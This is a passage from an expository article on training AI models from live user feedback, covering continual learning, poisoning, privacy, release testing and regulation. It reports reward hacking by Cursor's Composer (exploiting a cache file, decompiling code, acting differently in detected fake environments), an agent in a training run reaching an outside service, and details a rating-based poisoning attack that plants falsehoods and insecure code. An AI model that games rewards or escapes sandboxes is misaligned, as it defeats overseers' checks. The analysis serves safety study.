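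Replay doesn't solve this problem. In another experiment, a network began with five classes of images and received five more at a time until it had 100. It always trained on every class it had received so far, which should have kept it from forgetting the old ones. At first it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, but after 40 classes it fell behind. With all 100, its accuracy was 5 percent lower.

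In the most dramatic failure, the performance of a simulated ant-like robot learning to walk with PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although neither the robot nor the floor had changed. After 20 million steps, the robot was failing every episode.

In all three settings, ordinary training gradually removed the variety that the network's random starting weights had provided. Many units became inactive or duplicated one another. Dohare and colleagues propose a remedy called continual backpropagation, which keeps a running estimate of each unit's usefulness:

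$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|,$$

where *h* is the unit's output and $w_k$ are the weights that carry it to the next layer. From time to time, the algorithm replaces the least useful unit with a new one. The new unit gets random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb the network. It also gets a grace period, because otherwise its low usefulness would make it the next to go. In the 100-class experiment, a layer of 512 units lost about one unit every 200 updates.

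This eliminated the loss of plasticity in the 100-class experiment and gave the best results on the object pairs. Combined with a small penalty on large weights, it also kept the robot improving throughout 50 million steps. The penalty alone was enough to maintain learning on at least 5,000 object pairs.

It is unclear how soon loss of plasticity would affect a large language model. Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of such models too expensive. In a cheaper test, larger networks lost less plasticity than smaller ones but still lost some. The risk also depends on the number of updates. Each object pair took 3,000 updates, so 2,000 pairs took 6 million. A company that made one update every five hours would need more than 3,000 years to make that many, while an agent that updated its weights every second would need 69 days. The comparison is rough because one update to a large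 model uses far more data, but it suggests that loss of plasticity is a greater threat to the lifelong agent Silver and Sutton want than to a product like Composer.

Sutton has outlined a design for such an agent, called OaK (for "options and knowledge"). Every part of it would keep learning. The agent would also learn a separate learning rate for each weight, so that weights storing settled knowledge could change slowly while others adapted quickly. It would set itself subtasks based on features of its experience. For each subtask it would learn an option, meaning a way of acting that completes the subtask, then learn to predict the option's effects and use those predictions to plan. OaK was still only a proposal when Sutton presented it in 2025. It depends on networks that can learn indefinitely, and Dohare and colleagues tested their remedy only on networks far smaller than a language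 model.

### One answer and nothing to compare it with

Even a network that never forgot and never lost plasticity would need a way to tell whether a result was better than expected. GRPO does this by comparing several attempts at the same request. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) gives the formula for the advantage of attempt *i*, which determines how strongly training reinforces it:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

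Suppose the coding agent makes four attempts at the checkout bug and earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the two successful attempts more likely and the two failures less likely.

A live programmer normally sees one attempt. If they accept it, the reward and the mean are both 1, so the advantage's numerator (the reward minus the mean) and its denominator (the standard deviation) are both 0. Software usually adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the advantage 0. A single failure also gives an advantage of 0, so the model learns nothing from either outcome.

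OpenClaw-RL (Wang et al.) avoids this problem by using the judge's vote directly as the advantage. This works, but it makes learning noisier when most answers are good, because nearly every answer then gets the same reinforcement. Subtracting a baseline *b*, an estimate of the request's usual reward, reduces the noise. It doesn't bias the update as long as *b* doesn't depend on the answer.

To see how much this helps, suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0 and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. The noise in the update is roughly proportional to the average squared advantage:

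$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2\big] = p(1-p) + (p-b)^2.$$

If *p* is 0.9, this is 0.90 without a baseline and 0.09 with a baseline of 0.9, so that baseline cuts the data needed by about 90 percent. With votes of +1 and −1, as in OpenClaw-RL, a good baseline cuts it by about 64 percent.

The learner has to get the baseline from somewhere. PPO's reward-predicting network can supply it, but Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, object that this network is unstable to train and typically as large as the model itself. They instead keep a running estimate *v* for each prompt and update it after every attempt:

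$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\,(r - v).$$

The step size η is larger if the model has changed a lot since it last attempted that prompt, because the earlier results are then less relevant. On five sets of hard maths problems, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average than one trained with GRPO. In a simulation of agents whose tasks vary in length, training was 4.35 times as fast, because no attempt had to wait for the slowest one in its group.

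However, Xu and Ding could keep an estimate for each prompt because the same prompts came up again during training. A deployed coding agent is unlikely to see the same checkout bug in the same code twice, so a live learner would have to pool results from similar requests. *EBPO* (2026) offers some support for pooling, since it improves GRPO's baseline with results from other problems on the same topic. It outperformed GRPO by 11.28 percent on average with eight attempts per prompt, but a live user provides only one.

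Pooling also leaves some of the noise. Suppose half of all bug fixes are easy, with a 90 percent success rate, and half are hard, with a 10 percent success rate. A shared baseline of 0.5 gives an average squared advantage of 0.25, nearly three times the 0.09 that separate baselines for easy and hard fixes would give. Cursor's Tab model learns from single reactions, but it handles hundreds of millions of requests a day. Methods that learn from written replies compare the model's probabilities with and without the reply, so they don't need a group of attempts, but many users don't write a reply.

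### Notes instead of new weights

An agent can avoid all three obstacles by writing notes instead of updating its weights. Notes can't overwrite a skill or make a network less able to learn, and the agent doesn't need to calculate an advantage. Sutton criticises language models for not learning in use, but the account of knowledge he gave Patel doesn't obviously require weight updates. He said that knowledge consists of claims about the agent's stream of experience, which the agent can test against what happens next. A note that a shop's tests fail when prices aren't in whole cents is such a claim, provided the agent checks it and corrects it when it is wrong.

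*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) tested how much keeping notes helps a GPT-4o agent. The agent had to find objects in rooms it could only partly see. If it failed to reach a grey key but passed a grey star on the way, it wrote instructions for reaching the star in case someone asked for it later. When it found two routes to the same object, it kept the shorter description. Over 16 requests in each of ten layouts, its average reward was 80 percent higher than that of an agent without notes, and 42 percent higher than the next best method's. The agent reached the object on 34 of the 40 imagined routes that the researchers checked.

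The results were less clear in a simulated office, where the agent had to work out which colleagues had the information it needed. The notes saved about 1.6 messages per question, but an agent that wrote criticisms of its own attempts was slightly more accurate. The best method also varied between organisations. In both tests, the researchers put everything back in the same place after each request, so the notes stayed accurate, unlike notes about a changing codebase.

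A model's context also has limited room for notes. In Online Experiential Learning, Dong and colleagues found that the success rate rose as the model added lessons to its context and then levelled off. Training the model on the lessons raised the success rate further. On Frozen Lake, the smallest model solved 23.8 percent of puzzles with its lessons in context and 31.1 percent after training on them. By the third round, its answers were also about 30 percent shorter. But the researchers limited the lessons to 2,048 or 8,192 tokens, depending on their format, and the success rate might level off later with a much longer context.

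Direct comparisons favour notes over weight updates when the relevant experience is specific and recent. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' streams of related tasks, keeping past attempts in context helped much more than training with GRPO, and combining the two added little. In OpenClaw-RL, notes were as fast as weight updates when each simulated user had a separate model, but slower when the users shared one. GPT-6 Astra also achieved a near-perfect score on unfamiliar games without any change to its weights.

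Notes therefore seem the better choice for facts about one user or codebase, especially since a person can read and delete them. Weight updates are more useful for skills that many users need and that would take too long to write down. Neither kind of evidence covers an agent that has worked for the same person for years, which is the case Silver and Sutton care most about, so the claim that notes make weight updates unnecessary is still untested there.

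### What retraining every few hours avoids

A company that retrains in batches, as Cursor does, avoids some of these obstacles by never letting the model run unsupervised for long.

| Obstacle | Retraining every few hours | Written notes |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting | Tests can block a bad checkpoint, but only if they cover the lost skill | The weights don't change, but new notes can crowd out old ones |
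| Loss of plasticity | The company can restart from an earlier checkpoint or a new model | Doesn't arise |
| One attempt per request | Remains, though large batches average out some of the noise | No advantage to calculate, but one misleading result can become a lasting note |
| Learning about one user | Mostly lost when the company pools everyone's data | Available in the next session |

Restarting discards whatever the old weights had learned from users. A company could keep its logs and retrain from the original weights, as Physical Intelligence did with its robots, but logs of users' live reactions would be off-policy for the new model, since users were reacting to the old model's outputs. The company would have to correct for that difference or collect new reactions.

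## What safeguards does learning from live users need?

The company knows little about the users whose reactions train the model. Some may want to damage it, and many paste private material into it. If the company releases new versions every few hours, it has little time to check what each one has learned. An agent that experiments while it works can also harm people who have never used the product.

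### Tampering with a shared model

The best-known case of users making a live system misbehave is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and that it would record conversations to tailor its replies. Within hours it was posting racially and politically charged messages, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated effort by some users. Its experience with Xiaoice, an earlier chatbot that had been talking with 15 million people in China, hadn't prepared the company for what Twitter's users would do.

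Microsoft's chatbot Tay is weaker evidence about training than its reputation suggests. eWeek describes the account as first repeating what users said, which requires no learning, and later producing abuse of its own.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested an attack on a model's training. Their attacker is an ordinary user who can write prompts and rate answers but can't write the answers. To teach the model about an imaginary animal called a wag, the attacker asks it to flip a coin and say that wags live in the African jungle if the coin lands heads, or that no such species exists if it lands tails. The attacker gives the first answer a thumbs-up and the second a thumbs-down.

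The coin keeps both answers likely, which matters because training changes the weights most when the model is undecided, as with Cursor's Tab model. If the model always gave the same answer, rating it would teach the model little, and the attacker would never get to rate the other one. GPT-5 gave the planted answer in 43 percent of trials, so the coin can also draw that answer from a strong model, although the researchers couldn't train GPT-5 on the results.

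They trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated examples, 200 of them from the attacker. They used the same training method as Williams and colleagues, KTO.

| What the attacker planted | Model picks it from two choices | Model produces it unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Wags exist | 65% (5% before) | No effect |
| A false report about the stock market | 81% (34% before) | No effect |
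| Code that skips a security check | 53% | 60% |

The attack was better at swaying the model's choice between two answers than at making it state a falsehood in answer to an open question. With 2,000 planted examples out of 5,000, the model's answers to open questions about wags and the stock market still reflected its earlier training. In a preliminary run with 5,000 out of 10,000, it gave planted answers 16 percent of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant, probably because the model could already write it and the attack only had to make it more likely to do so. Results also depended on the training method. Hillel and colleagues call the effects of direct preference optimisation comparable, but the figures they report for it are much lower, at 11 percent for multiple choice and 5 percent for open questions.

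For a company with millions of users, it is more worrying that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. One person could supply 100 ratings in an afternoon, and with the false market report, that many planted examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the planted answer 73 percent of the time.

A single attacker can supply most of the feedback on an obscure subject, even when nearly all users are honest, because the others are rating answers about other things. If an attacker rates 200 answers about an obscure software library while other people give 10 million ratings on other subjects, the attacker supplies 0.002 percent of all ratings but all of those about the library. Everyone uses the same weights, so anyone who later asks about the library may get the attacker's false answer. If the attacker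 had written the same falsehood into their own agent's notes, it would have affected only them.

A company can limit how much any account contributes to training, or wait until many unrelated accounts agree before training on their feedback. An attacker can get around both safeguards by opening more accounts. Waiting for agreement also excludes correct feedback from small groups, such as twelve engineers who are the only users of a library. Removing prompts about coins wouldn't stop the attack for long, because it also worked with other wordings, such as asking the model to pick a random bit.

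Zephyr learned directly from the ratings, whereas OpenAI combines thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other rewards, including one for correctness. The correctness reward could cancel the attacker's influence if the grader can identify the planted claim as false. It would be less useful for a claim about yesterday's news or a library the grader has no information about.

### Private text in shared weights

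Many users who mean no harm paste contracts, medical questions and unreleased code into their chats. A model trained on such text can memorise parts of it, and Hillel and colleagues cite research that has recovered training data from language models.

How much a model can memorise depends on what it learns to produce. Tencent's Echo trains a model to reproduce code that programmers kept. The model would also learn to reproduce any password in that code, which is one reason Echo filters its examples. Reinforcement learning reinforces only text that the model wrote itself, which should expose less private data. But a coding agent often copies what it reads. If it opens the same configuration file in 300 sessions and repeats the access key in its edits, training reinforces the key along with the rest of the edits.

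Companies handle consent mainly through account settings. Under the consumer terms it introduced in August 2025, Anthropic can train on users' chats and coding sessions unless they decline. If they allow training, it keeps their data for up to five years. OpenAI's policy in 2025 let it train on consumer ChatGPT conversations unless the user turned this off, but even then, rating an answer could still give OpenAI the whole conversation for training. GitHub's 2026 policy allows training on data from individual Copilot users who don't opt out, while Cursor has a privacy mode in which it doesn't train on customers' code. OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub exclude most business customers from training by default.

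A consent setting records only the user's own decision, but the user may share a client's contract or ask about a relative's medical condition, and neither of those people has an account. Opting out later stops future training on the user's data but leaves the current weights unchanged. Frequent releases also give users less time to delete something they shared by mistake. If the company retrains once a year, someone who accidentally pastes a password has months to delete the conversation. With a five-hour cycle, the password may be in the weights within hours, and each later version starts from those weights.

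A stronger safeguard, differential privacy, limits what any training procedure *M* can reveal about one person. Let *D* and *D′* be two collections of data that are identical except that one lacks that person's records. The procedure satisfies the definition if, for every set *S* of possible models,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S).$$

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's records can affect a model. Developers cap each person's effect on an update and add random noise. If the privacy parameter ε is 0.1, adding one person's records can raise the probability of any outcome by at most 11 percent of its original value. The model would therefore be very unlikely to have memorised that person's password, and a single attacker would have little chance of teaching it something false.

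But the protection weakens with each update that uses the same person's data. Releasing every five hours means 144 updates in a 30-day month. If one person's data go into all of them, simply adding up the risk gives a total ε of 14.4, which allows the chance of an outcome to rise by a factor of almost 2 million. Better accounting methods give a smaller but still large total. The added noise also slows learning, and Cursor already needs large batches because its signal is so noisy. A company could use each person's data in only a few updates, which would preserve the guarantee but discard most of the data from heavy users.

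### Testing a model that changes several times a day

A company releasing every five hours would put out about 1,750 versions a year. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before it withdrew the April 2025 version for flattering users, and its tests still missed the problem. Automatic tests can keep up with a fast release cycle, but expert testers wouldn't have time to spend days talking to each version.

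The regression tests that Jackson and colleagues run before each Composer release are good at catching sudden damage to an ability they measure, but much worse at catching slow damage. Suppose a suite has 500 tasks, the model passes 60 percent of them and the company runs each task once per version. If the two sets of results are independent, the difference between versions has a standard error of about 3 points, which would hide a real drop of 0.1 points. If every version were 0.1 points worse than the one before, the model would lose about 14 points in a month without any single comparison showing a problem. Comparing each version with a fixed reference from months earlier, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the decline.

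False alarms are a problem too. If a company runs 20 independent tests on each version, and each test wrongly flags 5 percent of good versions, 64 percent of good versions will fail at least one test. The company must then either investigate most of its releases or loosen the tests and miss more real problems.

Tests also miss changes in behaviour that leave general ability intact. After Hillel and colleagues planted the wag, Zephyr's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed around 60 percent. Testers would have had to ask about wags to detect the attack, and nobody but the attacker would think to do that.

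Staged release, in which a small share of users gets the new version first, can find problems that the tests don't include. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in about 300,000 requests, but the company still has to recognise it. More traffic doesn't help find harm that takes time to appear, such as a security flaw that someone discovers six weeks later.

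Staging also conflicts with the reason Cursor releases so often, which is to get reactions to its latest version. If only 1 percent of users have that version on its first day, the other 99 percent are still reacting to an older one. Cursor can train on that off-policy data, learn from the 1 percent, or wait. Watching a new version for longer before wider release therefore slows the learning.

A company can replace a bad release with an earlier version, though this doesn't undo advice that users have already followed. When OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update, the rollback took around 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems, and some users had the flattering model for up to five days. A company on a five-hour cycle would have made 24 more releases in those five days, each trained partly on people's reactions to a faulty predecessor. It would have to discard those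 releases and the user reactions they were trained on. It would also need an earlier version worth restoring, and the one OpenAI restored was still somewhat sycophantic.

### Experimenting on people who didn't agree

Rollback is least useful when the agent acts on the world, because an agent that can send email, spend money or alter a database can do things that nobody can reverse. A customer might accept that risk for their own files when they agree to the terms of service, but they can't accept it on behalf of a stranger whose website their agent overloads.

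Even very rare accidents happen regularly in a popular product. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a day with 200 actions each, and try something unusual on 1 percent of those actions. If one in a million of these 2 million daily experiments does permanent damage, that happens about twice a day. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing such an accident in a sandbox first, developers would need about 3 million trials, and the sandbox would have to include whatever the agent might damage.

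Developers can let the agent experiment only with actions they know how to undo, and have a person approve the rest. Luo and colleagues similarly set hard limits on their cooling agent. But an agent restricted this way learns nothing about the actions it isn't allowed to try, and users who must approve many requests tend to stop reading them. It can also be hard to tell in advance which actions are reversible. For example, a programmer can undo a change to a price list only until a customer pays the wrong price.

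Even experiments in a designed environment can reach outsiders. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent in a training run reached an outside service. Later that month, the company proposed that developers work towards a safety case before frontier training continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, open to challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

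*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, summarises OpenAI's guidelines. Under them, developers should keep reward hacks from earning rewards, partly by reviewing the training data by hand and with AI agents. They should also use versions of the model in training to try to break out of their own sandboxes. A live monitor should alert someone on call and automatically pause a run before it does harm. Developers should keep records of what agents did in storage that nobody can alter.

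Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, adds that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve a run, and that the process allows for dissent. He thinks this would be a great improvement on current practice, but doubts it would be a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, and count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. Counting blocked attempts would be especially useful for learning from users, because a blocked attempt harms nobody and so no complaint would appear in the log.

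Mowshowitz also quotes an objection from Sean Heelan, who thinks OpenAI assumes its reinforcement learning must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. Heelan thinks a company shouldn't run the training unless it can first guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems. Mowshowitz would accept some interference if OpenAI could easily pay for the possible damage and did pay. Mowshowitz's condition suits an overloaded website better than leaked medical records, for which money is a poor remedy. Neither condition is easy to meet when nobody can say what an experimenting agent will try.

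The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but exclude internal and external deployment. A system that learns from live users doesn't fit that division, because its deployment supplies the training data. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and that a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. It also says that, for now, developers should train frontier models without live internet access.

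Cursor's method could in principle satisfy the rule about internet access, because the deployed model's weights stay fixed while it works and the company could train on the resulting logs in a cluster cut off from the internet. The reviews would be harder to fit in, since every checkpoint would need one at each stage. The lifelong agent that Silver and Sutton want would break the internet rule if it changed its own weights while using the live web.

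Caution also puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors don't follow. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed shared standards that would require any developer to show adequate safeguards before its models passed an agreed level of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open how to enforce these standards.

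### Legal rules for systems that keep learning

The fourth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 15*, part of the EU's AI Act, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any feedback loop that remains.

The fifth paragraph requires high-risk systems to resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change how a system behaves. This may not cover the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, because the attacker has an ordinary account and uses the rating buttons as the company intended. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find other legal difficulties in these provisions, and recent developments in machine learning may make the provisions harder to put into practice.

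The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties, according to a July 2026 summary in The National Law Review. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. An ordinary coding assistant or general chatbot is probably not high-risk, so Article 15 would not apply to most of the products that now learn from their users.

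The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more practical model for approving frequent updates, set out in its guidance on medical devices that contain AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In its original application, a manufacturer can include a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application. The previous edition (FDA, 2024) divides the testing part of the plan into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer can propose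 another approach that meets the law. Similarly, under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment if its developer specified the changes in advance.

A plan of this kind could help with the 1,750 versions a year. The developer of a coding agent might commit to letting it learn new libraries and project conventions but giving it no new tools or permissions. If a version scored more than 2 points below the last fully reviewed one on an agreed set of tests, releases would stop until someone had investigated. Because every version is compared with the reviewed one, a series of small declines would eventually exceed the limit. With these limits in place, an outside reviewer could examine the updating process once and check samples of its results.

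Such plans work best for a product with a narrow purpose. If software assesses skin lesions, doctors can compare its answers with biopsy results, and the manufacturer can define improvement fairly precisely. But there is no complete list of what a general assistant should do well. A plan for OpenAI's April 2025 update would have described better use of feedback, memory and fresh data, and would probably not have mentioned the risk of flattery.

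## Does deployment experience remove the need for design?

A company has to define what counts as an improvement before it can train on live use, just as it does when it writes a plan for future updates. Real users supply the requests and reactions, so developers don't have to invent them. But developers still make at least six kinds of choice, shown here for the agent that fixes the checkout page.

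| Choice | Example | Why more data doesn't answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Which events to record | Whether the editor checks the fix after an hour or a month | An event that nobody recorded isn't in the log |
| How to convert them into reward | Whether a needless question earns 0 or −1 | The log contains the question but not what it was worth |
| What to discard | Sessions in which the test server crashed | A model can learn to get its failures discarded, as Composer did |
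| How to weight competing signals | How much extra waiting a more careful fix justifies | Users disagree, and most never say |
| Which tests block a release | Whether a version that fixes more bugs may write less secure code | The harm may appear long after the decision |
| Which users count | Whether ten heavy users outweigh ninety light ones | The log favours heavy users unless someone corrects it |

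In Silver and Sutton's two-level scheme, users' satisfaction would adjust the weighting, but someone would still have to decide how to measure that satisfaction and when to ask users.

### Has the hand-engineering only moved?

A sceptic could conclude that developers have simply moved their hand-engineering from the environment to the reward. Dzhulgakov of Fireworks describes a similar shift, though not as a criticism. He says in Sequoia Capital's interview that people went from writing software to preparing training data, and are now "crafting the evaluation rules". He thinks this still takes experts who study examples and find where the product fails.

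The reward for Composer's simulated training shows how such rules accumulate. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the reward covers coding style and communication as well as correct code, and it penalises the model for creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. During training, the model began writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at times it stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor's researchers watch for such habits and add rewards to correct them. This resembles the pattern Sutton described in *The Bitter Lesson*, in which researchers keep improving a system by building in what they know.

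The reply is that choosing a goal is different from supplying knowledge of how to reach it. The rules of chess define checkmate as a win, but they don't include methods for protecting a king, so AlphaZero had to discover those. Similarly, developers can reward the coding agent for correct bills without teaching it to store prices in whole cents. The agent could find a method that they never thought of, and more computing power would help it search.

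Composer's length penalty is a good example of a goal that leaves the method open. Cursor subtracts an amount that depends on the effort *x*, a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}.$$

The developers choose *k* and *q*, which control how quickly the penalty for each extra unit of effort declines. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the penalty is nearly 1 for the first unit and about 0.1 for the hundredth. The formula reflects a judgement that people mind a delay more on an easy task than on a hard one. Composer learned to save time by making several tool calls at once, a method the formula doesn't specify.

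Cursor has also replaced some design with learning. When an agent's history no longer fits in its context window, the harness usually has a model summarise it using fixed instructions. Cursor's Composer model learns to write its own summaries, because the final reward for a task also applies to the summaries written during it. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that these learned summaries consistently led to fewer errors than summarising with a separate prompt.

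Users have to read code comments, so a penalty for cluttered comments is part of the goal. A penalty for relying on the terminal is harder to classify. It might reflect what users want to see, or only the engineers' belief about how good programmers work. A penalty is the kind of built-in knowledge that Sutton warned about if the company would drop it on finding that the penalized behavior led to equally good results and didn't bother users.

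The reply is therefore a valid defence against the bitter lesson as long as the reward describes results, but it doesn't show that there is less work to do. A chess programmer can state the goal once, while Cursor's researchers keep finding that they left something out of the reward.

### Composer learned mostly in simulation

Cursor also still uses designed environments. Jackson and colleagues write that simulated coding environments have worked very well, though the user remains the hardest part to simulate. They think coding suits reinforcement learning partly because a computer is much easier to reproduce than the physical world a robot acts in.

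Cursor trained Composer 2 in virtual machines that could each run a full development environment, including a web browser. Training used the same harness as the product, and Cursor ran a separate copy of its servers for tools such as semantic search, which finds code by its meaning. Each cluster could start more than 500 machines a second and manage hundreds of thousands. Cursor could also save a machine's files and memory mid-attempt and make copies that continued from that point.

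Running a product makes this kind of realism easier to achieve. AI Engineer's *Building Cursor Composer* (2025), an account of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, reports that the training environments shared infrastructure with the cloud agents Cursor was building for customers. Robinson says that early versions of the first Composer made too many edits, and that with more training the model increasingly searched and read files before changing anything. The model also benefited especially from semantic search, scoring 23.5 percent higher on questions about a codebase with the tool than without it. Robinson attributes this to the model having practised with that exact tool.

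Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Further pretraining on code, followed by reinforcement learning in these environments, raised its score on CursorBench from 36.0 to 61.3 percent. The report doesn't give the gain from each stage separately.

Even these environments differ from real use. Cursor makes some tools stricter in training so that the model learns to call them precisely. Cassano says that the model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake, and then tries tricks to earn more reward. The case for simulation is weaker if the model behaves differently in training than in the product, however accurate the virtual machines are.

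The design work did not shrink for the next model either. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2, because the model had begun to solve most of its training problems. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program with a large set of tests, and the model being trained must rebuild it. The tests supply the reward. Composer found shortcuts, which Cursor detected using monitoring agents. In one case, it found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the definition of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside library's interface.

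The differences from live use are as follows:

| | Designed environment | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | High for the computer, lower for the user | Real users and real work, but only from people who use the product |
| Resets | Available whenever developers want one | Rarely possible |
| Attempts at the same request | 16 or 128, in Dzhulgakov's examples | Usually one |
| Cost of an error | Some computing time | A user's time, and sometimes lasting damage |
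| Speed of feedback | As soon as the grader runs, often minutes after the attempt begins | Seconds for a suggestion, months for a hidden flaw |
| Rare cases | Only those that developers think to build, but repeatable | Many appear eventually, though developers may not notice them |
| Who can obtain the data | Anyone with enough computing power and suitable code | The company that runs the product, within its users' consent |

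### Building environments from usage logs

Developers can recover some of the missing resets by turning a logged session into a task. They restore the code as it was when the user made the request, give the model the same request, and write a grader. CursorBench builds tests this way. One task uses an engineer's short complaint that a program had reported failure even though its second and third attempts had succeeded. The agent has to read both the code and the server logs to trace the problem to a bug in a tool that converts the code into an older form of JavaScript.

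Real requests are also much vaguer than the ones people write for benchmarks. The median description in CursorBench is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks that Cursor examined. If developers trained a model on real sessions, it would practise working out what users meant.

This would be especially useful for rare problems. Suppose one request in 100,000 involves a particular kind of payment failure. A company would need about 12.8 million live requests to see 128 attempts at handling it. It could instead run all 128 attempts in a sandbox from a single recorded case, although they would all be attempts at the same example.

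Someone still has to design the grader. A grader that accepts only the code the user eventually kept will penalise better solutions, while a set of tests may not cover what the user cared about. The rest of the conversation is also hard to reuse, because the user was responding to the old agent's actions. If the new agent does something else on its first turn, the user's recorded second message may no longer make sense.

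### Simulating the user

A second language model can supply the missing replies. Developers give it a goal and some preferences, and it answers the agent's messages and may also rate the result. This makes conversations repeatable, and nobody is harmed when they go wrong. Jackson and colleagues call the research promising but note that the simulation unavoidably introduces modelling error.

Such an error can teach the wrong habit. Suppose the coding agent succeeds on 60 percent of vague requests if it starts immediately, and on 80 percent if it asks a question and gets an answer. Asking looks better with a simulated user who always answers. But if a quarter of real users never reply and their tasks go unfinished, asking succeeds 0.75 × 0.8 = 60 percent of the time. The agent would then gain nothing by asking, and would take up the time of the users who reply.

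Developers can test a simulator by having it respond to old messages and comparing its replies with the real ones. But this only tests it on the kinds of messages earlier agents sent, and training is meant to change how the agent behaves. A more modest option is to use simulated situations only to test agents. Cursor uses selected examples and written scoring rules to check how Composer handles ambiguous requests and interruptions.

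### Learning from results without a reward

A third approach does not ask anyone to rate the agent. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and Ohio State University, describes a middle way between imitating experts and reinforcement learning. The method starts with recordings of experts doing a task. At each step, the model proposes several other actions, and the training program carries them out and records what happens. If the task is to book a flight, one alternative might enter an invalid date and produce an error message.

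Zhang and colleagues tested two ways of learning from these results. The first, implicit world modelling, trains the model to predict the next state *s′* from the current state *s* and the action *a* by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{world}} = -\sum \log p_\theta(s' \mid s, a).$$

The model then learns to imitate the experts, as it would have done anyway. Nobody has to rate the error message, because the model only has to learn that an invalid date produces one.

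In the second method, self-reflection, the model sees the results of both the expert's action *a\** and its own alternative, and writes an explanation *c* of why the expert's was better. If a customer wants a shirt for under 20 dollars, the explanation might say that a red one matches the requested colour but costs 30. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reflect}} = -\sum \log p_\theta(c, a^* \mid s),$$

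so the model learns to produce the reasoning and then the expert's action.

Both methods beat plain imitation on all eight benchmarks with each of the three models tested, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the 8-billion-parameter model completed on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Imitation only | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
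| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| TravelPlanner (planning trips) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (using websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Predicting results (world modelling) helped most where the environment behaved consistently, while self-reflection helped more with tasks that had many constraints. On WebShop, the methods needed only an eighth of the expert recordings to beat imitation trained on all of them. They also improved results in unfamiliar versions of the tasks. On an unfamiliar version of ALFWorld, world modelling raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 63.3 to 78.1 percent.

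Seeing the results of alternative actions seems to matter more than writing explanations. When Zhang and colleagues had the model explain the experts' actions without trying any alternatives, its WebShop score fell from 47.3 to 25.0 percent. They also continued training with GRPO on three benchmarks. Models that had learned from early experience finished ahead of those that had only imitated experts, and a model with neither preparation did worst.

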